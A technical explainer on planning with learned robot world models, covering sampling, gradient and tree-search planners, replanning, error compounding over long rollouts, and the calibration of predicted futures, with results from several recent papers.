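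The other drawback is the amount of computation. At the full settings, one search takes 300 × 30 = 9,000 rollouts, or 45,000 predictions of one block each. Gao, Yang and Kingston tested smaller searches in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026). On 50 Push-T problems with DINO-WM, CEM solved 46 with 45,000 predictions per search, 43 with 15,000, 21 with 2,500 and none with 1,500. But a longer search can end in an adversarial plan, which succeeds in the model and fails when executed, as Tian, Wen and Li found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026).

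### Weighted averages and gradients

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, also samples plans and rolls them out, but it has no cut-off between elites and the rest. Each plan counts towards the new mean according to its cost:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-C_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\beta}}$$

The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the average favours the lowest-cost plans. With $\beta = 0.2$ and the six plans above, B gets about 70% of the weight, A 26% and C 5%, and the others get almost nothing. The new mean is a first movement of 14.6 cm and a second of 4.8 cm. MPPI depends slightly more on the model's accuracy than CEM does, because it uses the size of the cost differences as well as their order. In Gao and colleagues' simulated tests, their version of MPPI did nearly as well as CEM in a maze and on Push-T. It did worse at getting through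 a doorway (36 of 50 problems against CEM's 44) and at arranging a rope (10 against 23).

Both methods learn from a rollout only how good it was. Gradient-based planning also uses the slope of the cost. A neural network is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how the cost would change if it altered each action slightly, and then move every action downhill:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t}$$

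Here $\eta$ is the step size. For the plan of 16 cm and 2 cm, the slope is −0.04 per centimetre for the first movement and −0.03 for the second, so the planner lengthens both, the first slightly more. In principle, this needs far fewer rollouts than random sampling. But the model must also correctly predict how the outcome changes when the action changes slightly, as well as the outcome itself, and training on next states does not directly teach it to predict those changes.

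Zhou and colleagues found that when the robot carried out a whole plan without replanning, CEM reached the goal in 80% of maze problems and 86% of Push-T problems. Gradient descent on the same model reached it in 22% and 28%.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, suggest two reasons why gradient-based planning can fail. Gradient descent can reach latent states unlike any in the training data, and the search may get stuck in flat regions or poor local minima of the cost. To address the first problem, they ran the planned actions in a simulator and trained the model further on the recorded results, but this did not help gradient-based planning. To address the second, they shifted the recorded latent states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to still predict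 the recorded next state. This made the cost smoother, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat CEM on their tasks in about a tenth of the time.

The training that produces this smoothness could also teach the model to ignore small differences between movements, because the target stays the same even though the action has changed slightly. Those differences may determine whether a cup filled to the brim spills.

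### Growing a tree of predicted states

CEM, MPPI and gradient descent all improve a plan by changing it a little at a time. This works badly when the robot has to do something that brings no immediate benefit. If a block has to move left and the gripper is on its left side, the gripper must first travel around the block, and during that detour the block gets no closer to its target.

Gao and colleagues therefore used kinodynamic planning, an older family of methods for finding paths that a robot's dynamics allow. Their planner builds a tree of predicted states, starting from the current latent state. At each step, it picks a state in the tree, samples an action, uses the world model to predict the next state and adds that state to the tree. It stops when a predicted state is close enough to the goal or the tree reaches its size limit, then takes the path to the state nearest the goal. A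 short CEM search then refines this path.

The tree's growth depends on which state the planner chooses to extend. Under the RRT (rapidly-exploring random trees) rule, the planner picks a random target in latent space, or sometimes the goal, and extends the state nearest that target. This tends to grow the tree into empty regions. Under the KPIECE rule, the planner projects the latent states onto a low-dimensional grid and favours cells it has barely explored.

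The real-world test used a small robot arm that pushed a 5 cm cube across a table. The world model had learned from about eight hours of movement data that the robot collected by itself. Gao and colleagues tested each planner on 30 problems, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. RRT with polishing solved 29 and KPIECE with polishing solved 28, while CEM and MPPI each solved 23. On the ten problems that needed a detour, RRT solved 9, KPIECE solved 8, and CEM and MPPI each solved 5. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation. The tree planners were also faster in simulation. On Push-T, KPIECE with polishing solved 49 of 50 problems with a median planning time of 3.4 seconds, while CEM solved 46 with a median of 13.3 seconds.

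This tree search doesn't need gradients, but unlike a conventional motion planner, it doesn't check each step for collisions. It relies on the model to predict that the arm won't move through an obstacle. It is also designed to explore widely, so it runs the model on many unusual states. If the model wrongly predicts that the cup can pass through the laptop's open screen, the tree can include paths through the screen.

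### Replanning

A robot can use any of these methods to plan once and then execute the whole plan without using new observations, but replanning along the way usually works better. PETS, for example, replans after every action. In this approach, also called model predictive control (MPC), the planner searches $H$ steps ahead, the robot executes the first $K$ steps, and the next search starts from a real observation instead of a predicted one.

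In Zhou and colleagues' tests, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 80% to 98% in the maze, from 74% to 96% in the doorway task and from 86% to 90% on Push-T. Replanning can work with a less accurate model than executing the whole plan without feedback, because the end of the plan can be wrong as long as the beginning takes the robot somewhere from which it can still reach the goal.

With a small $K$, the robot corrects errors sooner but has to search more often. In the released settings that Maes and colleagues describe, the robot executes all 25 actions before it plans again. If water starts to slop over the rim during the third action, the robot executes 22 more before the planner receives a new image. With V-JEPA 2-AC, a larger world model described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the robot replans after every action.

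A longer horizon $H$ lets the planner evaluate outcomes further ahead, but it requires more computation and allows more prediction error to build up over the rollout.

### Four world models for planning

DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 all plan in latent space, but their latent states contain different information and their encoders are trained differently.

| System | Prediction | Training | Planning |
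|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | A 14 × 14 grid of image features | Frozen image encoder; dynamics learned from recorded images and actions | CEM, squared distance to a goal image |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A 16 × 16 grid of image features | Frozen video encoder; dynamics learned from under 62 hours of robot video | CEM, absolute distance to a goal image, one action at a time |
| LeWorldModel | One vector of 192 numbers | Encoder and dynamics learned together, without rewards | CEM, squared distance to a goal image |
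| TD-MPC2 | A latent vector, rewards and long-term value | All parts learned together, with rewards | Short search, scored by predicted rewards and the value of the last state |

DINO-WM uses the encoder from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. The encoder describes each of 196 image patches with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues argue that this grid preserves where things are. Their comparison supports this, since success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44% when they used DINOv2's single summary vector instead. More robot data also helped, raising success on Push-T from 8% with 200 recorded trajectories to 92% with 18,500. The success rate was only 34% on blocks with shapes absent from the training data.

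Predicting a grid takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues report a planning time of 53 seconds for a CEM search with 100 samples and 10 iterations, which uses a ninth of the rollouts in the full search. That is acceptable for a cup at rest on a table, but much too slow for water that is already sloshing. Newer hardware and lower numerical precision reduce planning time. Gao and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit calculation cut CEM's median time on Push-T from 45.6 to 13.3 seconds without reducing its success rate.

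Maes and colleagues attacked the problem by shrinking the latent state. LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It learns its encoder from scratch along with the dynamics, which carries a particular risk called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable and the training error is zero. Such a model would be useless for planning, because every plan would appear to reach the goal. The training objective therefore has two terms:

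$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second projects a batch of latent vectors $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along each direction do not follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder gets a large penalty because its values form a single spike. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs much tuning.

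LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and on a task with a two-jointed arm, slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions, and worse at a simple two-room navigation task. Its success on Push-T qualifies the argument for grids, because it shows that a single vector can be enough if, unlike DINOv2's summary vector, it is learned to predict the effects of actions. All these tests had goals only about 25 time steps away.

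V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder has about a billion parameters and, as Zidan and colleagues note, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. A second network of about 300 million parameters then learned how a robot's actions change the encoded scene. This network trained on Droid, a collection of recordings of people remotely operating a Franka arm. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts. In part of its training, the network had to predict two steps in a row from its own output, to reduce the build-up of errors in rollouts.

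The encoder turns a camera image of fewer than 200,000 numbers into a latent state of 16 × 16 × 1,408, or about 360,000. The latent state is larger than the image, but its features are easier to predict and compare than pixels. Planning takes a lot of computation because the robot runs a complete search using these large states for every action.

*V-JEPA 2* describes tests on physical Franka arms in two laboratories, with no further training for either laboratory. One camera filmed the table, and a goal image defined each task. The tasks were reaching a point, grasping an object, and picking it up and placing it elsewhere. For reaching, the planner limited each action to about 13 cm of movement. The comparison systems were Octo, a VLA fine-tuned on all of Droid, and a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model that predicted the results of actions. The paper presents the tests as evidence that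 a planner can perform these basic skills in new surroundings. The tests are harder than Push-T in a simulator, but picking and placing a dry object is still easier than carrying water.

### When distance is a poor guide

Latent distance to the goal image was a poor measure of progress in the detour problems of Gao and colleagues, where planners used it as the cost to minimise. In one run, the cost stayed flat for about 60% of the path while the gripper went around the cube, then fell once the gripper began to push. The sampling-based planners CEM and MPPI often stalled on that plateau because none of the action sequences they sampled scored better than the others. Gao and colleagues call the goal metric the weakest link in their system.

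The distance also depends on what the encoder records and how heavily each feature counts. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predictions back into images, the cube was in about the right place, but the gripper's angle was less reliable, especially in longer rollouts. When a robot is holding a cup, that angle determines the cup's tilt. If the latent state barely records it, an upright cup and a tipped one are almost equally close to the goal. In a grid of features, a shadow across many patches can add more to the distance than a change in the water line, which may affect only one or two.

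A model can plan poorly even when its latent states contain all the information it needs. In the two-room task, Maes and colleagues could read the robot's position almost perfectly from the latent states of both LeWorldModel and PLDM, an earlier model, but PLDM planned better. The researchers suggest that the dynamics or the planning procedure caused the difference.

A different way to judge the end of a rollout is a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the robot will collect from a given state onwards. The planner searches a few steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards $r$ and lets the value function $V$ account for everything after that:

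$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(\hat z_t, a_t) + \gamma^H V(\hat z_H)$$

The discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Training moves $V(z_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma V(z_{t+1})$, the reward for one step plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Over many updates, information about the goal spreads backwards to the value estimates of states many steps away from it.

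Suppose the laptop stands between the cup and the shelf, and the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until the cup reaches the shelf. One five-step plan moves straight ahead and stops beside the laptop, 10 cm from the shelf. From there the arm has to back out and go around, which takes another 15 steps. Another five-step plan moves sideways and ends 30 cm from the shelf, with a clear path that takes 6 more steps. If the planner scores plans by their final distance to the shelf, it picks the direct plan. If it instead adds up the rewards and uses an accurate value function to estimate those after the fifth step, with no discounting, the direct plan scores −5 − 15 = −20 and the sideways plan scores −5 − 6 = −11. The planner then picks the sideways plan, even though it still searches only five steps ahead.

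TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2024, plans this way, but it needs rewards, which someone has to define for each task. Zhou and colleagues trained it on their recordings without rewards, and it solved none of the problems in four tasks. That result is weak evidence of how well TD-MPC2 works when used as intended, since they had removed the signal it learns from. A value function can also take the goal image as an input, so one function covers many goals. Maes and colleagues trained two such functions from recordings for their comparisons, but used them to train policies rather than to guide a search.

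A value function is a learned prediction, and the planner applies it to states predicted by another learned model. If a rollout ends in a state unlike those in the training data, the value estimate may be as unreliable as the rollout, and a search for the highest score will favour states whose value the function overestimates.

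## Why long horizons are hard for learned dynamics

The planners described above mostly solve short problems, such as pushing a block into place. Fetching a cup from another room, opening a cupboard and putting the cup inside takes much longer. Researchers would call this a long-horizon task, but they use that term for at least three different things.

A "long horizon" can mean that the planner needs many prediction steps. At ten steps per second, moving a cup past a laptop in five seconds takes 50 steps, and errors can build up at each one. *PILOT* (2026), which describes a planner for robot arms, uses the term for problems that extend beyond what one planning call can predict.

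A long horizon can also mean that the task has many subtasks. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats such a task as a sequence of skills and looks for the sequence most likely to succeed as a whole. If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten subtasks in a ten-step task succeed 60% of the time. A task with 42 subtasks, the average in DreamZero's training recordings, would succeed only 12% of the time, even if each subtask were short and easy to predict.

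Finally, it can mean that the reward arrives late. If the robot gets a reward only when the cup reaches the shelf, a planner that looks five steps ahead can't distinguish a good start from a bad one, even with a perfect model.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Suppose the model's prediction is never off by more than $e$ after one step, whatever the state and action. Suppose also that the real dynamics $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that one step under the same action multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. For example, if two cups start 1 mm apart and the arm moves both in the same way, they are at most $L$ mm apart one step later.

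Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_t$ and the real state $s_t$. The rollout starts from the real state, so $\delta_0 = 0$. After that, the error has two parts:

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t) - f(\hat s_t, a_t) \rVert}_{\text{new error, at most } e} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert}_{\text{old error, at most } L\delta_t}$$

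The model $\hat f$ makes a new error, and the dynamics stretch the error that was already there. The error is therefore at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $H$ steps, the sum is

$$\delta_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $He$ when $L = 1$. For a one-step error of 1 mm, the bound is as follows:

| Stretching per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
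|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 4.1 mm | 6.5 mm | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm |
| $L = 1$ | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 50 mm |
| $L = 1.1$ | 6.1 mm | 15.9 mm | 57.3 mm | 1.16 m |

At $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds 10 mm, however long the rollout. At $L = 1.1$ it can exceed the reach of a Franka arm after 50 steps, although the model is just as accurate at each step. At this value the bound on the error doubles about every seven steps, so halving the one-step error allows only about seven more steps of prediction.

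*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound that also covers random dynamics. It shows that $L$ can be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the model, and that the bound is exact for some linear systems.

This suggests training for a small $L$. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, recommend latent states in which the learned functions change slowly, but warn that such states may also increase the one-step error. For example, an encoder that ignores the water in the cup would make the dynamics smoother, but the model would miss every spill.

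### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner compares plans by their total reward, so the error that matters to it is the error in that total. The usual bound is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

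Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ actually collects from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the total the model predicts. The largest error in the predicted reward is $\epsilon_R$, and the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities is $\epsilon_T$. For example, a model that puts 5% of the probability in the wrong place has $\epsilon_T = 0.1$. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. In this bound, the effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, and the effect of dynamics errors grows with its square. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some methods keep their rollouts below about ten steps.

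The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, correct rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.1$, it allows an error of 495, although the total reward can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step, until more than all of it is in the wrong place. They keep track of how much is still in the right place and obtain

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1 - \epsilon_R}{1 - \gamma(1 - \epsilon_T/2)}$$

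which gives 83 for the same numbers. Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because some systems reach it exactly. Imagine that a real cup has a 5% chance of spilling at every step, that the robot gets a reward of 1 per step until it spills and nothing afterwards, and that the model never predicts a spill. The model then predicts a total of 100, and the robot collects about 17. A small error at each step can therefore hide most of the cost of a permanent failure.

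Most systems are not this bad. Timor and colleagues derived a bound on error from Lipschitz constants and tested it on 525 artificial control problems with slightly wrong models. The bound always held, but the median ratio of the bound to the real error was 29 on one set of problems and 286 on the other. The bound is loose partly because a Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive point anywhere, which a given rollout may never visit.

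The bound also requires $\gamma L(1 + L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_\pi$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, $L_\pi$ must be below about 0.01. Many feedback controllers react more strongly than that, and Timor and colleagues leave this case open.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that error accumulation is the main problem, because in theory errors build up no faster in model-based methods than in most model-free ones. He suspects that the main problem is the one-step error itself. The simulation lemma requires accurate next-state probabilities, but engineers usually train a model to output a single state that is numerically close to the recorded one. For example, a predicted image that shows a cup halfway through a shelf may differ from a real image by only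 a few pixels, but no real state looks like that, and the model has to start its next prediction from it.

Jiang thinks numerical closeness is enough when the value changes smoothly with the state. This is often true of the distance to the shelf but not of spilling, which one more degree of tilt can cause.

### Contact

When the arm moves freely, $L$ can be close to 1, and contact can even reduce it. When a gripper's fingers close around a cup, starting positions a few millimetres apart lead to nearly the same final position. But contact can also increase $L$. A cup moving towards the edge of a shelf slides onto it if the cup is 1 mm above the edge, but catches and tips if it is 1 mm too low. If a 1 mm difference in height becomes a 30 mm difference in position within one step, $L$ is 30 for that step. A rollout with an error of 9.9 mm could then be wrong by about 30 cm after a single contact.

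These jumps are also hard for networks to learn. In a small example from *ContactNets* (2020), a standard network was trained on 20 noisy measurements of an object hitting the ground. The network smoothed over the sudden change in velocity and predicted that the object would sink well into the ground. *ContactNets* instead learns smooth quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and calculates the impact from them. This worked better than the standard network, but engineers have to build the rules of contact into the model.

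More data may not solve the problem. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (2021), models of the stiffest contacts improved little with 100 times more training data, and they were still worse than models of soft contacts trained on the smaller dataset. Current world models are far larger than the networks in these experiments, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still describes long rollouts as intrinsically brittle in scenes with a lot of contact, where objects are also often hidden and more than one outcome may be possible.

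### How far ahead current models can plan

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far ahead a target can be before a world model stops being useful for choosing actions. They trained dynamics models on top of five frozen image or video encoders, including DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, and tested them on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

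For each test, Alrasheed and colleagues took a moment from an expert's successful demonstration and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The model rolled out each sequence and scored it by how close its closest predicted state was to a target later in the demonstration. They define the *plannable range* as the largest tested distance to the target at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

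With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps. A dynamics model with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but had the same range.

One test replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The planner still looked five steps ahead, and its success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to 20. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps. The planner's failures with the simulator come from judging a short rollout by its distance to a faraway target, not from compounding error. The same flaw stalled CEM in the detour problems of Gao and colleagues. The score was misleading on the drawer-closing task, where about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was 20 steps away, but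 none did once the rollout was long enough to reach it.

Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the simulated arm on 16 tasks, with 20 episodes per task. They used the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder.

| Steps predicted | Target | New observation after every step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Image of the finished task | No | 23% |
| 5 | Image of the finished task | Yes | 30% |
| 30 | Image of the finished task | No | 36% |
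| 30, with fewer candidate plans | Image of the finished task | Yes | 47% |
| 30 | Image of the finished task | Yes | 52% |
| 5 | Expert's state five steps ahead | Yes | 76% |

The 30-step planner with 47% used the same amount of computation as the five-step planners, and the other two 30-step planners used six times as much.

These results are good evidence that the distance to the target was the main limit in this setting, but they don't show that prediction errors are harmless. With 30-step rollouts, new observations raised success by 16 points, which suggests that drift mattered there. In another comparison, on eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, extending the rollout from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the exact simulator. This comparison is rough because the two planners used different distance measures, but it suggests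 that model error matters more once the rollout is long enough to reach the target.

The range did not increase on recordings of real robots. Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the ranking test on 2,958 episodes from BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from a small robot arm, and found a range of zero to five frames, or at most one second at five frames per second. The released V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions higher when the target was one frame ahead, but its rankings were close to chance at ten frames. It had not been trained on this robot, and the test did not involve controlling a real arm, so its range could be longer in a laboratory like those in its training data.

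### Drift in predicted video

Models that predict video have a related problem. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) explains that they learn to continue real frames but must continue their own in a long rollout. The network has never seen slightly wrong frames as input, so each error makes the next more likely and quality drops quickly. Training on more video does not effectively solve this, according to *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026).

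One way to measure the effect of feeding predictions back into a model is to run it twice on the same recording, once with the real frames as input at every step and once with its own predictions, and compare the errors. *SkyJEPA* (2026) does this for quadrotor drones and finds a much smaller gap between the two errors for a model that predicts latent states than for its baseline. However, a drone in free flight touches nothing, so this is weak evidence about robot arms, which touch the objects they handle.

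Image quality is a weaker measure. *HorizonDrive* (2026) reports that the quality of its simulated driving videos stayed stable over 19 consecutive chunks, while that of a competing method's videos got steadily worse. Its score compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a rollout can score well and still show the wrong future, for example if it drifts towards scenes that were common in the training data.

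### Shorter rollouts

The simplest remedy is to predict fewer steps. In the table of error bounds, cutting the rollout from 50 steps to 5 at $L = 1.1$ reduces the largest possible error from 1.16 m to 6.1 mm. A value function, as in TD-MPC2, can then estimate the reward after the last predicted step, so the planner can still choose a good detour.

However, this moves much of the difficulty into the value function. The plan's score includes the value function's error weighted by $\gamma^H$, which is 0.95 for five steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, so nearly all of the error remains. The value function also needs enough data to learn how events many steps apart are connected.

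### Subgoals and hierarchies

Alrasheed and colleagues got their best result by giving the planner nearby subgoals, which are intermediate states that the robot should reach on the way. These subgoals came from an expert solving the same problem. The planner also needed a trained dynamics model. In an earlier comparison, the same planner with an untrained model succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, even with the expert's subgoals. A robot in a new situation has no such expert, and finding good subgoals without one remains an open problem.

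Hierarchical planning tries to generate subgoals automatically. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains one model to predict far ahead in large steps and another to predict in small ones. The planner first searches with the large steps, where each action stands for a chunk of motor commands. The predicted states then become subgoals for the small-step search. On a real Franka arm, given only an image of the final result, this method picked up an object and placed it correctly in 70% of trials. Single-level planning never succeeded. In simulation, the hierarchy needed up to three times less computation.

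*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and Rabbat, 2026) gives each level its own latent space so that the higher levels can leave out detail. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. The method also improved plans in tests on recordings of real robots, but these plans were not run on a robot.

Large steps do not remove the stretching in the real dynamics. Suppose a model predicts ten small steps at once, with an error of at most $E$. Over 50 small steps it makes five predictions, and the error is at most

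$$E\,\frac{L^{50} - 1}{L^{10} - 1}$$

With $L = 1.1$ this is about 73 times $E$. If $E$ is 15.9 mm, the bound for ten chained steps with 1 mm of error each, the total is 1.16 m, as before. If the model can predict ten steps ahead to within 5 mm, the total falls to 37 cm. A hierarchy therefore reduces compounding error only if one long prediction is more accurate than the chain of short ones it replaces. It also shortens the search, which may explain much of the improvement.

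*PILOT* takes its subgoals from a video model that generates images of intermediate stages, and uses a pretrained policy to guide its search for actions. Alrasheed and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a VLA proposed eight action sequences and the world model chose the one that came closest to an expert's subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77% on the 16 tasks, and from 25% to 49% on variants of tasks from the training data. Success stayed near zero with new kinds of objects or movements, because none of the VLA's proposals were good.

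### Predicting events

A model can also predict from one event to the next instead of using a fixed time step. For the cup, it might predict the scene when the fingers close, when the cup leaves the table and when it touches the shelf. This takes three predictions instead of 50, and none has to start or stop in the middle of an impact. Agia's sequences of skills work similarly because the planner predicts the result of each skill rather than each motor command.

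If a model predicts only from one event to the next, someone has to decide which events count or train a network to recognise them. The model also leaves out whatever happens between events. For example, a cup may reach a shelf upright after half its water has spilled on a laptop, and a model that predicts only the cup's position at each event would miss the spill. A safety check would still need predictions at a finer time scale.

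### Memory

Some errors in a long rollout occur because the model has lost information. If a robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a laptop for several seconds, a model with a short memory may predict that the table behind the arm is empty. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists memory-augmented models as a way to preserve the state over longer horizons.

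Memory takes more computation, and it can be out of date if someone has moved the laptop. It also doesn't reduce stretching. During a rollout, the memory fills with the model's own predictions, including the wrong ones. The models of Alrasheed and colleagues used the last four states as input, and the study didn't test whether a longer memory would extend their range.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

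Training on several predicted steps in a row, as with V-JEPA 2-AC, helps a model handle its own prediction errors. When Alrasheed and colleagues increased the number of predicted steps in training from one to five, the range over which the model could plan with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder doubled from five steps to ten. Training on up to 20 steps brought no further gain, and the range did not improve with the VideoMAEv2 encoder.

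*Persistent Robot World Models* uses reinforcement learning to reward a video model for accurate rollouts. *HorizonDrive* trains its model to recover from its own prediction errors. These methods need more computation because each training example requires a whole rollout. They can also be hard to optimise when there is contact. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* warns that the difficulty of multi-step training grows exponentially with the number of steps.

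A model can also learn only so much from recordings, because they contain only the actions that someone took. To train it on the actions a planner would choose, engineers have to find out what those actions do. Agrawal and colleagues used a simulator for this and describe needing one as a major drawback. The alternative is to carry out the plans on a physical robot, including the bad ones.

### What replanning corrects

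Replanning works best for errors that are small, visible and reversible. If the cup is 1 cm to the left of where the model predicted, the robot can plan its next movement from the cup's actual position.

Replanning gives the planner a new observation, but it does not correct the model or change how the planner scores its plans. If the model underestimates how far the water moves when the arm brakes, it will do so again in the next search, from a slightly different position. For these reasons, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30% when Alrasheed and colleagues' planner looked five steps ahead towards a distant target.

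Accurate control can make a wrong subgoal more harmful, because it brings the robot to the wrong place more reliably. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of water, and the upper level of its planning hierarchy chooses a subgoal with the cup directly above a laptop because its latent state leaves out the water. The lower level will correct small deviations and move the cup exactly there. Replanning at the upper level helps only if a new image changes that level's prediction. If the image matches the prediction, the planner will probably choose the same subgoal again, and the error may not be visible until there is water on the keyboard.

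## What it means for a predicted future to be overconfident

A planner could avoid some of these errors if it had a measure of how reliable each prediction is, but that measure can also be wrong.

A prediction is overconfident when it states or implies more certainty about a future, or a better outcome, than the real results justify. Suppose a model gives each predicted future a probability $c$ of coming true. The model is overconfident at a confidence level $p$ if

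$$P(\text{the future occurs} \mid c = p) < p$$

Some models predict a total reward instead of a probability. Such a model is overconfident if its predicted total $\hat G$ is higher on average than the total $G$ that the robot actually collects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G - G] > 0$$

The agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a learned version of Doom is an extreme case.

Both conditions apply to many predictions taken together. One spill after a prediction of 90% success doesn't show that the model is overconfident, since one in ten such predictions should fail. High uncertainty isn't a fault. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) attributes the danger to narrow forecasts about situations the model knows little about, because a planner can then rank an unreliable plan as reliable.

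### Five properties of a predicted future

People often use "good prediction" to mean several different things. A predicted future can have any property in the table below without having the next one. In the last case, the missing property is the first one, realism.

| Property | Meaning | Case in which it holds without the next |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The future looks like something that could happen | A video shows the cup reaching the shelf above a dry laptop, but the real cup spills |
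| Accurate | The future is close to what happens | The predicted position of the cup is only 2 mm off, but the model gave a margin of 0.2 mm |
| Calibrated | The stated confidence matches how often such predictions come true | A model gives every movement a 10% chance of a spill. Overall 10% do spill, but gentle movements almost never do and jerky ones often do |
| Consistent with its action | The future is what this particular action would cause | The model predicts that a jerk will spill the water, and it does |
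| Favourable | The future has a low cost | The cup passes through the edge of the shelf and arrives on time |

Existing models show some of these gaps. The *DreamTrue* paper (2026) warns that its video model for robots may generate interactions that look plausible but are physically incorrect when the camera's view is limited. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three versions of LeWorldModel on a simulated running robot. The predicted features changed in roughly the right direction overall, but the predicted effect of an action on the robot's speed was less accurate than assuming the action had no effect.

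A predicted future is overconfident if the model assigns it too high a probability, or if it is more favourable than the real one. A realistic video can still be overconfident, and its realism may make an observer trust a wrong prediction more.

### Calibration

To check calibration, an engineer groups predictions by their stated confidence and counts how many in each group came true. In an invented example, a model predicted 300 times that a cup would reach the shelf without spilling.

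| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 2 points |
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 8 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |

The model is close to calibrated at 50% confidence and badly overconfident at 90%. If a planner accepted only plans with at least 90% confidence, the model would predict at most 10 spills in 100 attempts, but 30 would occur.

Two common summaries are the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by group size, and the *maximum calibration error*, which is the largest gap. Here they are 0.10 and 0.20, and the average understates the gap in the group that matters most to this planner.

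Such a check needs many trials. Even a perfectly calibrated model that makes only ten predictions at 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

A model can also be calibrated overall but overconfident about one kind of task. Suppose it predicts success 1,000 times with 90% confidence, 900 times for moving dry objects and 100 times for moving full cups. If 830 of the dry-object predictions and 70 of the cup predictions come true, the model is right 90% of the time overall, but the cups spill three times as often as it predicts. This matters because a planner may choose far more movements of one kind than the test did. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studies this problem for conformal prediction, a way of setting error margins from held-out data. One of its experiments uses 192 recorded steps of a physical Franka arm and keeps the model fixed while changing only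 the data used to set the margins.

A planner needs predictions that are calibrated and that also give higher probabilities to the movements more likely to succeed. If 70% of all movements succeed, a model that gives every movement a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help the planner choose between them.

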